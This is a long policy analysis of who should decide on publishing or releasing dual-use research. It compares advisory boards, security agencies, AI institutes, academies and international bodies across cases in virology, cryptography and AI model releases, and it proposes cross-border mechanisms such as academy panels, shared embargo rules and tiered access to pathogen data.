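| National advisory boards | Weak: editors were free to ignore the NSABB on bird flu | Strong: the NSABB drew on many fields for the flu papers | Medium: the NSABB had a secret briefing only at its second flu review | Medium: NIH staffed the NSABB and had funded the flu studies | Medium: the flu papers took the NSABB months | Medium: its flu advice settled Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's |
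| Security agencies | Medium: the NSA could block Nicolai's patent but not a journal article | Strong: the NSA was ahead of the academic cryptographers | Strong: the NSA knew which foreign ciphers it was reading | Weak: the NSA uses the kind of flaws it judges in the equities process | Strong: agencies in the equities process answer within five days | Medium: the pause the NSA reportedly requested in 2026 covered three American companies |
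| AI institutes | Weak: AISI could not have stopped Mythos Preview | Strong: AISI ran whole simulated attacks with Mythos Preview | Medium: AISI works with GCHQ's defensive arm but does no spying itself | Medium: AISI published its Mythos results, but the American centre no longer publishes | Strong: AISI reported on Mythos Preview within weeks | Weak: the American centre tested DeepSeek's models only after release |
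| Academies | Weak: the US academy could publish the milk paper but not suppress it | Strong: the 1982 panel included a former NSA director | Medium: the 1982 panel had secret briefings, but PNAS had to rely on what officials told it | Strong: the 1982 panel favoured openness although the Pentagon helped to pay for it | Weak: the academy settled the milk paper in a month only because it owned the journal | Weak: Wein took his argument about milk to the *New York Times* |
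| International organisations | Weak: the WHO had no say over the horsepox paper | Medium: the WHO gathered flu experts, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no staff to assess mirror bacteria | Weak: the WHO's flu report mentions no briefing on attackers | Medium: the WHO needed countries to go on sharing flu viruses | Medium: its flu panel met within weeks, but it gave no known advice on horsepox in 14 months | Medium: many countries follow its smallpox rules, which leave out horsepox |
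| Temporary expert groups | Weak: Anthropic, not CIRG, decided to publish the lattice papers | Strong: CIRG's members improved the lattice attack | Weak: the cryptography study group of 1980 had no clearances | Medium: a worried foundation helped to assemble the mirror bacteria group | Strong: CIRG assessed the lattice papers in two weeks | Medium: the mirror bacteria warning apparently ended attempts to build them |

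Each rating is based on one or two cases, and another case could change it. For instance, the European Union's AI Office has more authority behind it than the other AI institutes because the European Commission can order a recall.

None of the three kinds of institution has strong authority over releases. The offices that could stop a release outright were mostly licensing authorities, such as the Dutch export office in Fouchier's case and the US Commerce Department in Anthropic's. Licensing offices have to rely on others to judge how dangerous a release is.

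### Secret information and an interest in secrecy

Security agencies know most about attackers because they spy on them, but they can also use undisclosed weaknesses for spying. Academies and journals have no such use for them, but they can't check an agency's claims about a threat. Michael Selgelid, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, wrote in the WHO's *Bulletin* in 2009 that the danger of the mousepox paper depended on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox virus, perhaps from alleged former Soviet weapons stocks. If anybody had good information on that, it was classified, so the scientists and editors who published the paper could not take it into account.

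A regulator can lean towards secrecy even if it has no intelligence role. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) point out in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that people will blame the regulator if a paper it allowed leads to an attack, but will not thank it if the paper leads to a vaccine ten years later. The regulator therefore has reason to overestimate the harm and underestimate the benefit.

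The academy's 1982 panel and the NSABB in March 2012 are exceptions to this pattern. Both received secret briefings, and both mostly favoured openness. Showing secrets to outsiders who have no use for them therefore seems workable, although its weakness is that the agency chooses what they see.

### Advice and the people who follow it

The NSABB's advice had no legal force, and at least one editor did not feel bound by it. In an earlier case, in 2005, the board voted unanimously that *Science* should publish a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, then wrote that he would have published it even if the board had voted against publication.

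Still, people often do what advisers recommend. The US health department accepted both of the NSABB's recommendations on bird flu, although the second reversed the first, and cryptographers changed two papers after the NSA raised problems. But advice to publish is easy to follow, because authors and editors already want to publish. When the health department asked PNAS to withhold the milk paper permanently, the academy refused. In December 2011 the flu journals agreed to redaction only on a condition that nobody met. The eight cases therefore provide very little evidence that a journal will permanently withhold something important because an adviser asks it to.

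American policy makes a compromise harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that the 1985 directive has no category between classified and unrestricted research, so export controls were the only way to redact the flu papers. Classifying them was impractical because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Given these limits, editors have almost always published such papers in full.

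AI companies seem to have been more willing to comply when, according to Reuters' sources, the NSA asked them to pause cryptography research. A request is harder to refuse when it comes from a government that is also a customer and that had forced one of the companies to switch off two models a few months earlier.

### Late reviews and temporary groups

Apart from the mirror bacteria group, nearly all the arbiters first saw a finished paper, a finished model or a flaw in a product already on sale. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to keep work secret at a late stage can also reward people who want notoriety or citations, because the dispute makes their work famous.

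Some funders check for possible misuse earlier, when they review grant applications. Three large British funders of medical and biological research, including the Wellcome Trust, began doing this in 2005. Early checks have rarely stopped anything either. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the Trust had flagged three proposals by the end of 2006 and judged none of them a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both on grounds of scientific merit.

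Journals find even less. Rappert reports that of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology, three went to an additional security review. The publisher of *Nature* judged that 28 of the 74,000 biology submissions it received between 2005 and 2008 (about one in 2,600) had dual-use potential, and it rejected none for that reason. Dangerous papers may really be that rare, but many editors were hardly looking for them. In a survey that *One Study, Two Paths* describes, David Resnik and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 400 life sciences journals. Of the 155 that answered, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such manuscripts but had never heard the term "dual-use".

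Temporary groups can start at once because they have no procedure to follow, but this also means outsiders cannot check how they chose their members or dealt with conflicts of interest. CIRG had published no rules for selecting cases, and the WHO's flu meeting included the two scientists whose papers it was judging. The choice of members can also decide the result. *Limiting open science?*, a review that calls for other groups to join researchers in governing dual-use work, notes that whoever controls the invitations may be able to keep dual-use problems off the agenda.

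Standing boards have formal rules, but governments can use those rules too, as the US government did when it dismissed 11 NSABB members in 2014. International organisations have often had to improvise. *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, a comparison of American and Australian oversight, argues that the WHO lacks the resources and the will to govern research, and therefore looked for "ad hoc solutions" to the flu dispute.

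Improvisation also leaves each participant with only part of the evidence. In *H5N1*, a retired judge's account of the flu dispute, Ehrlich (2014) compares the participants to the blind men in the Buddhist parable who each touch one part of an elephant and then fight over what an elephant is.

### Who should decide

Scholars disagree about who should make the final decision on publishing a dangerous paper. Some would leave it to scientists and journals, some would give it to governments, and others want panels that include both.

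The first argument for letting scientists judge is that they can tell whether a method is new, whether it works and what others could build on it, while an official may not see why a study matters. Scientific freedom also has practical value. Resnik argues that the threat of censorship can put people off useful research, even if the government never carries it out. In 2004, the US National Research Council recommended that the scientific community govern itself on publication.

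On a more radical defence, scientists need not consider the likely uses of their results at all. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this scientific isolationism and examines whether it can be justified. This view would be a poor basis for an arbiter, because an arbiter's task is to consider those uses.

The best objection to letting scientists decide is that judging a threat takes different skills from judging an experiment. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues that a profession has the right to govern itself only in matters its members are trained in, as doctors are in medical practice. Biologists have no special knowledge of terrorism. Selgelid adds that scientists' careers depend on publication, and that people who chose science as a career are likely to value its progress more than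 security. The horsepox case fits this criticism well, since poxvirus specialists approved a colleague's paper without asking a security expert.

Evans and colleagues argue for a government role using a hypothetical case in which a laboratory finds an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Hardly anyone would want the authors and an editor to decide alone whether to publish the recipe, even those who would accept this for ordinary papers. If so, the state is sometimes justified in censoring science, and the dispute is about when and under what controls.

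A government can call almost any unwelcome publication harmful, and researchers who can't predict what officials will object to may avoid a whole subject. To guard against this, Evans and colleagues borrow two safeguards from free speech law. The first is the separation of powers, under which the body that censors should be independent of agencies that face short-term political pressure. The second is a strict test for the most intrusive measures, which must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to it and restrict communication as little as possible.

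The philosopher Thomas Scanlon considered laws against publishing instructions for making explosives from household materials. A general power to ban speech that raises the risk of violence would threaten political freedom, because radical political pamphlets can also lead to violence. Scanlon thinks people could reasonably accept a ban on the instructions if it is worded so that no government can use it against its critics.

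The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models would probably fail the strict test. It applied to every foreign person, and within weeks the government found a less restrictive option, which was to restore access for selected organisations. The temporary withholding of the botulinum toxin sequence comes closer to passing, because it covered one detail and was to last only until there was an antitoxin.

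However, independence has a drawback, as Ian Levy argued about Britain's process for software flaws. A censor fully independent of the security services might know too little about threats to judge what to release any better than a journal would.

Mixed panels are meant to solve this problem by including members with each kind of knowledge. Revill and colleagues describe two examples. France's advisory council on biosecurity, created in 2015, has six members, three from government agencies and three nominated by the French Academy of Sciences. Israel's council has 15 members, a mix of ministry experts and academics, and advises the health ministry on applying a 2008 law on research with dangerous pathogens. Salloch would similarly combine the German Ethics Council's proposed law with the scientific bodies' self-governance.

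Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024), in *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, want people from outside virology and outside the United States to help shape American rules. That seems fair, since a pandemic that began in an American laboratory would spread to other countries.

But members of a mixed panel may still disagree. A council of three officials and three academics can split evenly, leaving someone else to decide. Whoever appoints the members also keeps much influence over the answer. For a disputed paper, a mixed panel still seems easier to defend than officials or academics alone, provided all its members can see the same evidence. It would be a better arbiter if informed people usually reached similar conclusions about the same work.

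### Do expert reviewers agree?

Hardly anyone has tested how the three kinds of institution compare. The most direct study, *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), found very little earlier research in which several reviewers assessed the same projects.

In 2021 the researchers recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students through iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, and through a wider pool of risk assessors. Each participant assessed up to four real projects from past competitions, including a fungus for killing cockroaches and bacteria that produce the drug psilocybin. For each project, they read four to eight pages of background and answered questions adapted from the US government's guide. They then rated the overall risk of misuse from 1 to 5 and chose which of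 eight measures to recommend, ranging from extra training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project.

The experts disagreed widely. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the measures. Each expert recommended 2.43 of the eight measures on average, or 30%, and two people picking measures at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time. The experts agreed more often on the drastic measures, modifying or stopping a project (81% of the time), mainly because few of them wanted to do either.

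Experts' ratings varied as much as students' did, though experts rated the projects as somewhat less risky on average (2.3 against 2.9). The questionnaire also made no measurable difference, at least to the students, who rated each project before and after completing it. Institutions that rely on forms like RAND's therefore have grounds for caution, though a form can still be a useful record of people's reasons.

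Greene and colleagues also calculated how such disagreement could affect a university's review panel, which under American policy needed at least five members. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on spreading a crop-protecting virus by insect would have stopped it. If that share is typical, a random panel of five has a 24% chance of including no one who would stop the project. If two universities each convened such a panel to assess the same project, there would be a 36% chance that only one of the panels included an opponent.

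Reviewers would probably disagree less in practice than they did in the study, where they worked alone and could not question the teams. The projects were also probably borderline, because the researchers looked for ones that had raised concern and iGEM's rules exclude the most hazardous work. However, an arbiter also sees mostly borderline cases, because clear ones can be settled without it. The sample was small, and all the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe.

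Experts can also agree and still be wrong, but their accuracy is harder to test because nobody knows the true risk. It is still worrying that they gave their lowest average rating, 1.6, to the cockroach project and that none of them would have stopped it, because iGEM's organisers regard that project as a near miss and tightened their rules after it. The organisers may have overreacted, but if they were right, the experts underestimated the project that most needed their attention.

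Experts on the threat itself also disagree. In *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, Boddie and colleagues (2015) asked specialists in national security, biosafety and biosecurity how likely an attack and the misuse of research were. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The opinions of the 59 participants remained "quite diverse", according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*. So giving a panel access to security specialists may add opinions without settling the question.

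The NSABB's votes on two bird flu papers offer a rough comparison. The members had talked to one another, questioned the authors and heard the same secret briefing. They agreed completely about Kawaoka's paper but split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's, so two members chosen at random would have agreed on the second paper 53% of the time. Evidently, members who discuss a case and share the same evidence can reach a consensus on one paper but not on a very similar one.

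Reviewers may not agree on what they are looking for. Greene and colleagues asked the experts what percentage of current synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern. The answers ranged from 3% to 100% and averaged 46%. That average is more than a thousand times the share of biology papers in which *Nature*'s publisher saw dual-use potential. The fields and the questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of projects carry little or no dual-use risk.

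They suggest some inexpensive improvements. Panel members should think about a project alone and each state a view before the discussion begins, so that the most senior or confident person does not set the tone. Reviewers should give a score and also write down what harm they expect and how it would happen. They could also receive basic public information about possible attackers, such as how many people have the necessary skills. Reviewers might still disagree, but it would be clearer whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

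## What is missing when the risk crosses borders

Suppose a small British company, funded entirely by private investors, discovers a change that would make a known virus harder to treat. The team includes two researchers at a Dutch university and plans to post its paper on an American preprint server, a website where researchers publish papers before any journal has reviewed them. An outbreak could begin in any country, including one with no connection to the work.

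British safety inspectors can regulate how the company handles the virus, but not what it writes. No public funder is involved, so no grant conditions apply. The investors could insist on a delay, though they probably want publicity. The British patent office could forbid publication on grounds of security or public safety, but only if the company applied for a patent.

When the British authors send a draft to their Dutch colleagues, they are exporting knowledge. The British government could try to require a licence, but the Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers regulate ordinary scientific communication only as far as necessary. The Dutch government could demand a licence before the Dutch authors send the paper to America, as it did with Fouchier. A refusal would bind only the Dutch authors, and the British authors could still upload the same file.

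The managers of the American server may decline to post the paper. The US government can ask them to decline, but the First Amendment leaves it little power to insist. If they decline, the authors can post it on another server or the company's own website. A health ministry in Kenya, which might have to deal with the outbreak, has no legal role. It could ask the WHO to hold a meeting, and the WHO could advise.

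The unilateralist's curse therefore also applies across borders. If the British team, the Dutch team and a reviewer who has seen the draft each have an 80% chance of respecting a request to wait, the chance that all three do is 51%.

### Private money

The US policy of July 2026 bans certain federally funded experiments, so it would hardly apply to this company. Tonix's horsepox project was in the same position. Revill and colleagues record that one participant at the 2018 Zagreb workshop argued that companies have no duty to publish and that some of their research becomes visible only through patents. Others replied that many companies had taken voluntary measures against misuse.

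A company that keeps a dangerous method as a trade secret temporarily limits the information hazard. The gap in oversight appears when the company wants to publish work that nobody outside it has reviewed.

Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the workshop about a tool that gets little attention, the conditions that patent owners can put into their licences and into the agreements under which they send materials to other laboratories. Owners of stem cell patents, for example, could specify in every licence whether the licensee was allowed to use the technique for cloning. Such a contract can bind users of a technique in another country, which a domestic grant condition usually can't. But it affects only people who ask for a licence, and the patent itself makes the method public.

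### Export law

Many governments restrict exports of sensitive knowledge as well as goods, and they take much of what they control from shared lists. The Australia Group agrees the list for biology and chemistry, and the Wassenaar Arrangement agrees one for other technology with both civilian and military uses, including encryption. Both are informal groups of about 40 countries. Each member applies the lists through its own laws, and the laws treat scientific papers differently:

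| | What the law exempts | Effect on a paper about listed civilian technology |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Information that people publish or intend to publish, and the results of open basic and applied research | Authors can normally send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or editors without a licence |
| European Union | Public information and "basic scientific research" | Each member state decides what counts as basic, so a licence may be necessary |
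| Britain | Much the same as the EU, with extra protection for scientific communication in the 2002 act | A licence is possible but the government has to justify it |
| Japan | Transfers of knowledge for the purpose of publishing it | Authors can normally submit a paper without a licence |
| Australia | Most publication of civilian technology | No prior permission, but the defence minister can prohibit a particular publication |

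The difference between the first two rows largely explains why Kawaoka could publish his flu paper without a licence dispute and Fouchier could not. American law exempts applied research from licensing if scientists share it openly, while European law exempts only work that is not mainly directed at a practical aim. A study meant to help health officials recognise dangerous viruses arguably has one.

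Revill and colleagues note that officials now often rely on laws written for goods with both civilian and military uses when they oversee research that could be misused. Those laws were designed to keep equipment and know-how from particular buyers. A licensing office can refuse a shipment to one country and allow it to another, but a paper on a public website is available in both.

Identical exemptions would spare honest authors some confusion. But an agreed text as generous as the American one would not stop our British company, and one as narrow as the European one might require licences for thousands of harmless papers. China belongs to neither group, so a common text would leave out one of the largest producers of research.

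### Briefings and clearances

When the NSA warned about encryption in December 2026, how much a government knew about the problem depended on its relationship with Washington. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC had received a classified briefing, so its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, could tell the public that he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Officials without a briefing could not check these reassurances.

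Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European officials and researchers fear having to depend on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of their digital security. The fear is reasonable even if the NSA's advice is good. The NSA works for the US government and collects intelligence abroad, and a European bank cannot appeal the agency's decisions about what to reveal.

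The same may be happening with AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of the government's approach, and points out that no other federal agency has the staff and skill to do the work. The account does not name its sources. If it is right, the United States already has a fairly strong arbiter for AI releases, whose decisions also affect users abroad. Those users' governments may not know that any decisions have been made.

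The NSA's proposed security clearances for cryptography work at AI companies would widen the gap. According to the Reuters story in Geo News, private employees often need clearances for sensitive government work, but the US government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Cryptography would be a particularly odd field to start with, because two Belgians designed AES, the cipher that the US government uses for secret documents, and most of the designers of ML-KEM worked in Europe. A clearance rule could exclude some of the people best able to judge how serious a weakness is and what should replace the broken system.

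Clearances might reduce theft, but a company can limit access to one finding without excluding foreigners from the whole subject.

### Preprint servers

Journals are an imperfect checkpoint, and authors can skip it by posting preprints. Participants at the Zagreb meeting worried about this in 2018, before preprints became routine in biology during the covid pandemic.

Some servers do screen. The largest one for biology, bioRxiv, uses volunteer scientists to help check submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. This is probably hard to do well because dual-use papers are so rare. Suppose a server receives 26,000 biology papers a year, and one in 2,600 has dual-use potential, the share that *Nature*'s publisher found among its own submissions. That makes ten such papers. If the screeners catch nine of them and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will also flag about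 260 harmless papers, and only about 3% of the papers they flag will have dual-use potential.

A well-funded server might be able to handle five false alarms a week. Deciding how to respond to an alarm is harder, because the screeners have no threat intelligence and, in most countries, no official to ask. They can reject the paper, but its authors may post it elsewhere the same day. Servers could warn one another about papers they have refused, but a shared list of dangerous manuscripts would itself be a target for theft.

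### No body with both mandate and capacity

Charo told the workshop that no single international institution has both the mandate and the capacity to oversee dual-use biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has a relevant mandate but hardly any staff, and the WHO has experts but no power over publications. Several institutions can offer a place to discuss the subject.

The UN Security Council comes closest to being able to bind every state. In a report on the governance of dual-use research, Letourneur, Binder and Dupont point to its Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all states to have suitable laws, including export controls, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution does not mention scientific publication, and each state writes its own laws, so the differences in the table above remain.

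International arrangements nevertheless cover biology better than AI or cryptography. No treaty covers weaknesses in encryption, and no equivalent of the WHO can call a meeting about one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, one of the most important international groups that set technical standards, works through public mailing lists that anyone can join. This helps people find mistakes in a proposed standard, but they can't discuss an attack there without making it public. International bodies on AI share research and compare tests, but none can decide on a release.

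Letourneur and colleagues argue that common standards are difficult because people in different cultures judge risk by different values, and because competition between research teams or states can push them to take risks. A government that fears losing its lead may accept a danger that its neighbours would not. Most of the proposals that follow are meant to work around this problem, and none would require every government to accept the same level of risk.

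### A panel drawn from several academies

The clearing house that a participant suggested in Zagreb could be a standing panel of experts nominated by national academies. An author, editor or preprint server manager with a worrying manuscript could ask a few of them for an opinion within, say, ten days. This would fill a gap for privately funded work and preprints, because people now have no obvious place to ask about them.

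The academies and each person who submitted a paper would have to agree, but no treaty would be necessary. Academies from rival countries have cooperated before. The nine people who planned the Zagreb workshop came from eight countries, including the United States, Russia, Argentina and Indonesia. But they were organising a policy discussion, and handling a secret manuscript together would require much more trust.

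The main objection is that the panel would have the same weaknesses academies have had before. Authors could ignore it, it would know little about possible attackers, and some academies are close to their governments. The French council on biosecurity suggests a partial answer to the lack of intelligence, because France's academy of sciences and the government's security secretariat oversee it jointly. Each national group on an international panel could consult its own security service and report a conclusion without the evidence. The other members would have to take that conclusion on trust, which they might do for a close ally but probably not for a rival.

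The panel would also have to be easy to use. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization warned in Zagreb that researchers may come to see oversight as one more thing in a "bucket of things" that get in the way of research. Researchers would submit few papers to a panel that required a long form and took three months to respond.

### Shared embargo rules

Software companies often agree on a date for publishing a flaw, but governments have no common rule for sharing advance warnings with one another. A group of national cyber agencies and AI companies could agree beforehand on how long a finding may stay secret, which agencies to tell, and how much to tell them.

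The most useful rule would probably be to tell every participating agency on the same day which algorithm is weak, but keep the method of attack among the discoverers and a few reviewers. Under this rule, a German agency would have known in December 2026 whether to begin with elliptic curves or RSA.

The companies and the governments of the countries where they work would have to consent, and the US government would be the hardest to persuade. It would object that spies could use the warning too, since they could learn where to search from a name alone. National laws are a further complication. China, for example, requires software flaws to be reported within 48 hours, so a secret could reach a ministry that had not joined the agreement.

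Even without the largest economies, a rule among allies would improve on the present arrangement, in which Britain got a briefing and other allies may not have. It would also give companies an answer when a government asks why they did not tell it earlier.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

The flu papers of 2012 came out in full partly because nobody could arrange to share the details only with people who needed them. A permanent system of tiered access would provide that option. Most biological data would stay public, registered users could get somewhat sensitive data, and only vetted researchers could work with the small part most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five such levels and focuses on data that could train a hazardous AI model.

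A single country would achieve little by restricting access to genetic sequences. The three main public databases of sequences, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchange their contents daily. If the American database restricted a new sequence and the European one accepted it, the restriction would fail within a day. The operators and funders of all three would therefore have to agree to any restriction, and journals would have to stop requiring authors to make such data public.

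Scientists already accept registration in some cases. GISAID, a database that many countries use to share flu and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. It set these terms mainly to reassure countries that wanted credit for their data, and some of those countries shared more as a result. But some scientists lost access and complained that they had not received a clear explanation. A registration system designed for security would need published rules and a way to appeal.

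The main objection comes from countries that supply samples. They would be handing over viruses from their own patients, and a committee abroad might then refuse their scientists access to the results. Delays during an outbreak could also lead to deaths. Both problems would be smaller if the top tier were very small and every country that contributed a sample automatically had access to the data from it. That guarantee would give more people access, and some governments would consider that too many for an extremely dangerous dataset.

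Tiers also cannot protect data that are already public, because people have copied them. The system could protect only new work, and it would take years to have much effect.

### Joint work by the AI institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union started a network of AI safety institutes. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network is a forum for technical cooperation and has no power over companies.

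Its first joint test, which several of the institutes ran that autumn, used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta had already released. They examined its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in different languages, partly to learn whether separate institutes would get comparable results. In 2025 members tested AI agents, including their cybersecurity skills. This was sensible groundwork, because institutes can't settle a disagreement about danger if they measure it differently. But testing a public model avoids the difficulties of testing a secret one.

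If the members examined unreleased models together, a country without a large AI company could learn about the risks before its hospitals had to defend against them. It would also be harder for one government to suppress a joint result. Joint examination would need the consent of the developers and, since the export order of June 2026, of the US government.

The objection is that the network is losing the member it most needs. The American centre no longer publishes its research and, according to VandeHei, the NSA now makes the more important judgements. Institutes working on a joint project with the centre might therefore never see the test results used to decide whether a model is released. The other institutes could still do useful work on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission once they are public. If they reached a common finding within days of a release,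 defenders in all the member countries would at least know what they faced.

### A wider role for the UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and their main task is to summarise the evidence each year in a report that informs policy without prescribing it. The mandate excludes military uses. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, the United States voted against the decision.

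The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven areas, including security, and is meant to give all member states a shared evidence base. The panel said that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, a difficulty that applies equally to release decisions. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners then met in Geneva for a two-day discussion, previewed in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

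Critics have already complained about what is lost in reaching consensus. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's attempt at a neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the models. This omission matters because a release decision needs somebody who is answerable for it. Salvaggio concedes that the panel's report elsewhere lists "design and deployment decisions" among the primary drivers of harm, so the panel has not ignored the question entirely.

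A body that reports once a year and works in the open could not judge an unreleased model or a secret attack on encryption. But it could collect evidence on past release decisions, which nobody else is doing. Developers and agencies could tell it, perhaps a few years later, what they had withheld, how long it stayed secret and who else found it. That would give future arbiters a better estimate of rediscovery times than the handful of software studies they have now.

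The General Assembly could give the panel this task by a majority vote, but the companies and agencies would have to supply the records voluntarily. The NSA is unlikely to do so, and the companies would worry about lawsuits. Even a partial collection would be useful if the panel stated clearly what was missing.

### Leaks and vetoes

The most serious objection to nearly all of these proposals is that an international arbiter would have to see the hazardous information before judging it, so more people could leak it. And if the arbiter included rival states, one of them might block a decision or use what it had learned.

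A leak matters more the longer the secret would otherwise have lasted. If a panel of 12 considers a finding for a month, and we again assume that each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in that time, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. If hostile groups would rediscover the finding in a year on average, there was already an 8% chance of losing the secret that month, and the panel raises it to 13%. If rediscovery would take 17 years on average, the panel raises the chance from 0.5% to 6%, which is twelve or thirteen times as high. The objection is therefore strongest for findings that hardly anyone else could make, and much weaker for those that several AI companies reach at about the same time.

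The comparison should also include current practice. By the first week of December 2026, people at two AI companies, several American agencies, at least one foreign agency and apparently Cloudflare knew something about the weaknesses in encryption. Since the information had already spread this far, telling twelve more people would not have exposed a well-kept secret.

A panel judging the risk may not need to know the whole secret. Someone who claims to have broken a signature scheme can prove it by forging a signature on a message that the panel chooses. The panel then knows the attack works, without learning how. This demonstration is possible only if the attack is practical to carry out, and it reveals which scheme is broken. In biology, a panel can't confirm that a virus is dangerous from a harmless demonstration, so it would have to read the paper or rely on somebody who had.

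Whether a single state can veto a recommendation depends on the arbiter's voting rule. Suppose five states must all agree before the arbiter can recommend a delay, and each has a 20% chance of objecting for reasons of its own. At least one will object 67% of the time. If blocking the recommendation takes three objections, it will be blocked only 6% of the time. An advisory panel could go further and publish its majority and minority opinions, as the NSABB did on the flu papers, so that a rival state could disagree without preventing the others from giving advice.

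Governments have also found ways around a blocked committee. The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its export control list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. When agreement became harder after Russia invaded Ukraine, several other members introduced matching controls on quantum computers and other technology under their own laws. They got much of what they wanted without a formal decision, but countries outside the group of allies had no say.

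Rival states sometimes accept supervision. The United States and Russia, for example, let WHO teams inspect their two known stocks of smallpox virus. A method of breaking encryption is different because a state can have one without anybody else knowing, and has a strong reason to use it secretly. No inspection would show that a government had disclosed everything it knew.

So the objection seems right about a world arbiter that would receive every dangerous method and decide by unanimous vote. It is much less persuasive against a panel that advises on timing, or an agreement to share the names of weak algorithms. Either could start among countries that already trust one another.

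Leaving China out of the embargo would still have a drawback. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would continue the research that Americans could not do, and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If a Chinese laboratory found the same weakness a few months later, the exclusion would have protected the secret only for those months. The Chinese government would then have to decide whom to warn, and no agreement would oblige it to tell anyone in Europe or America.
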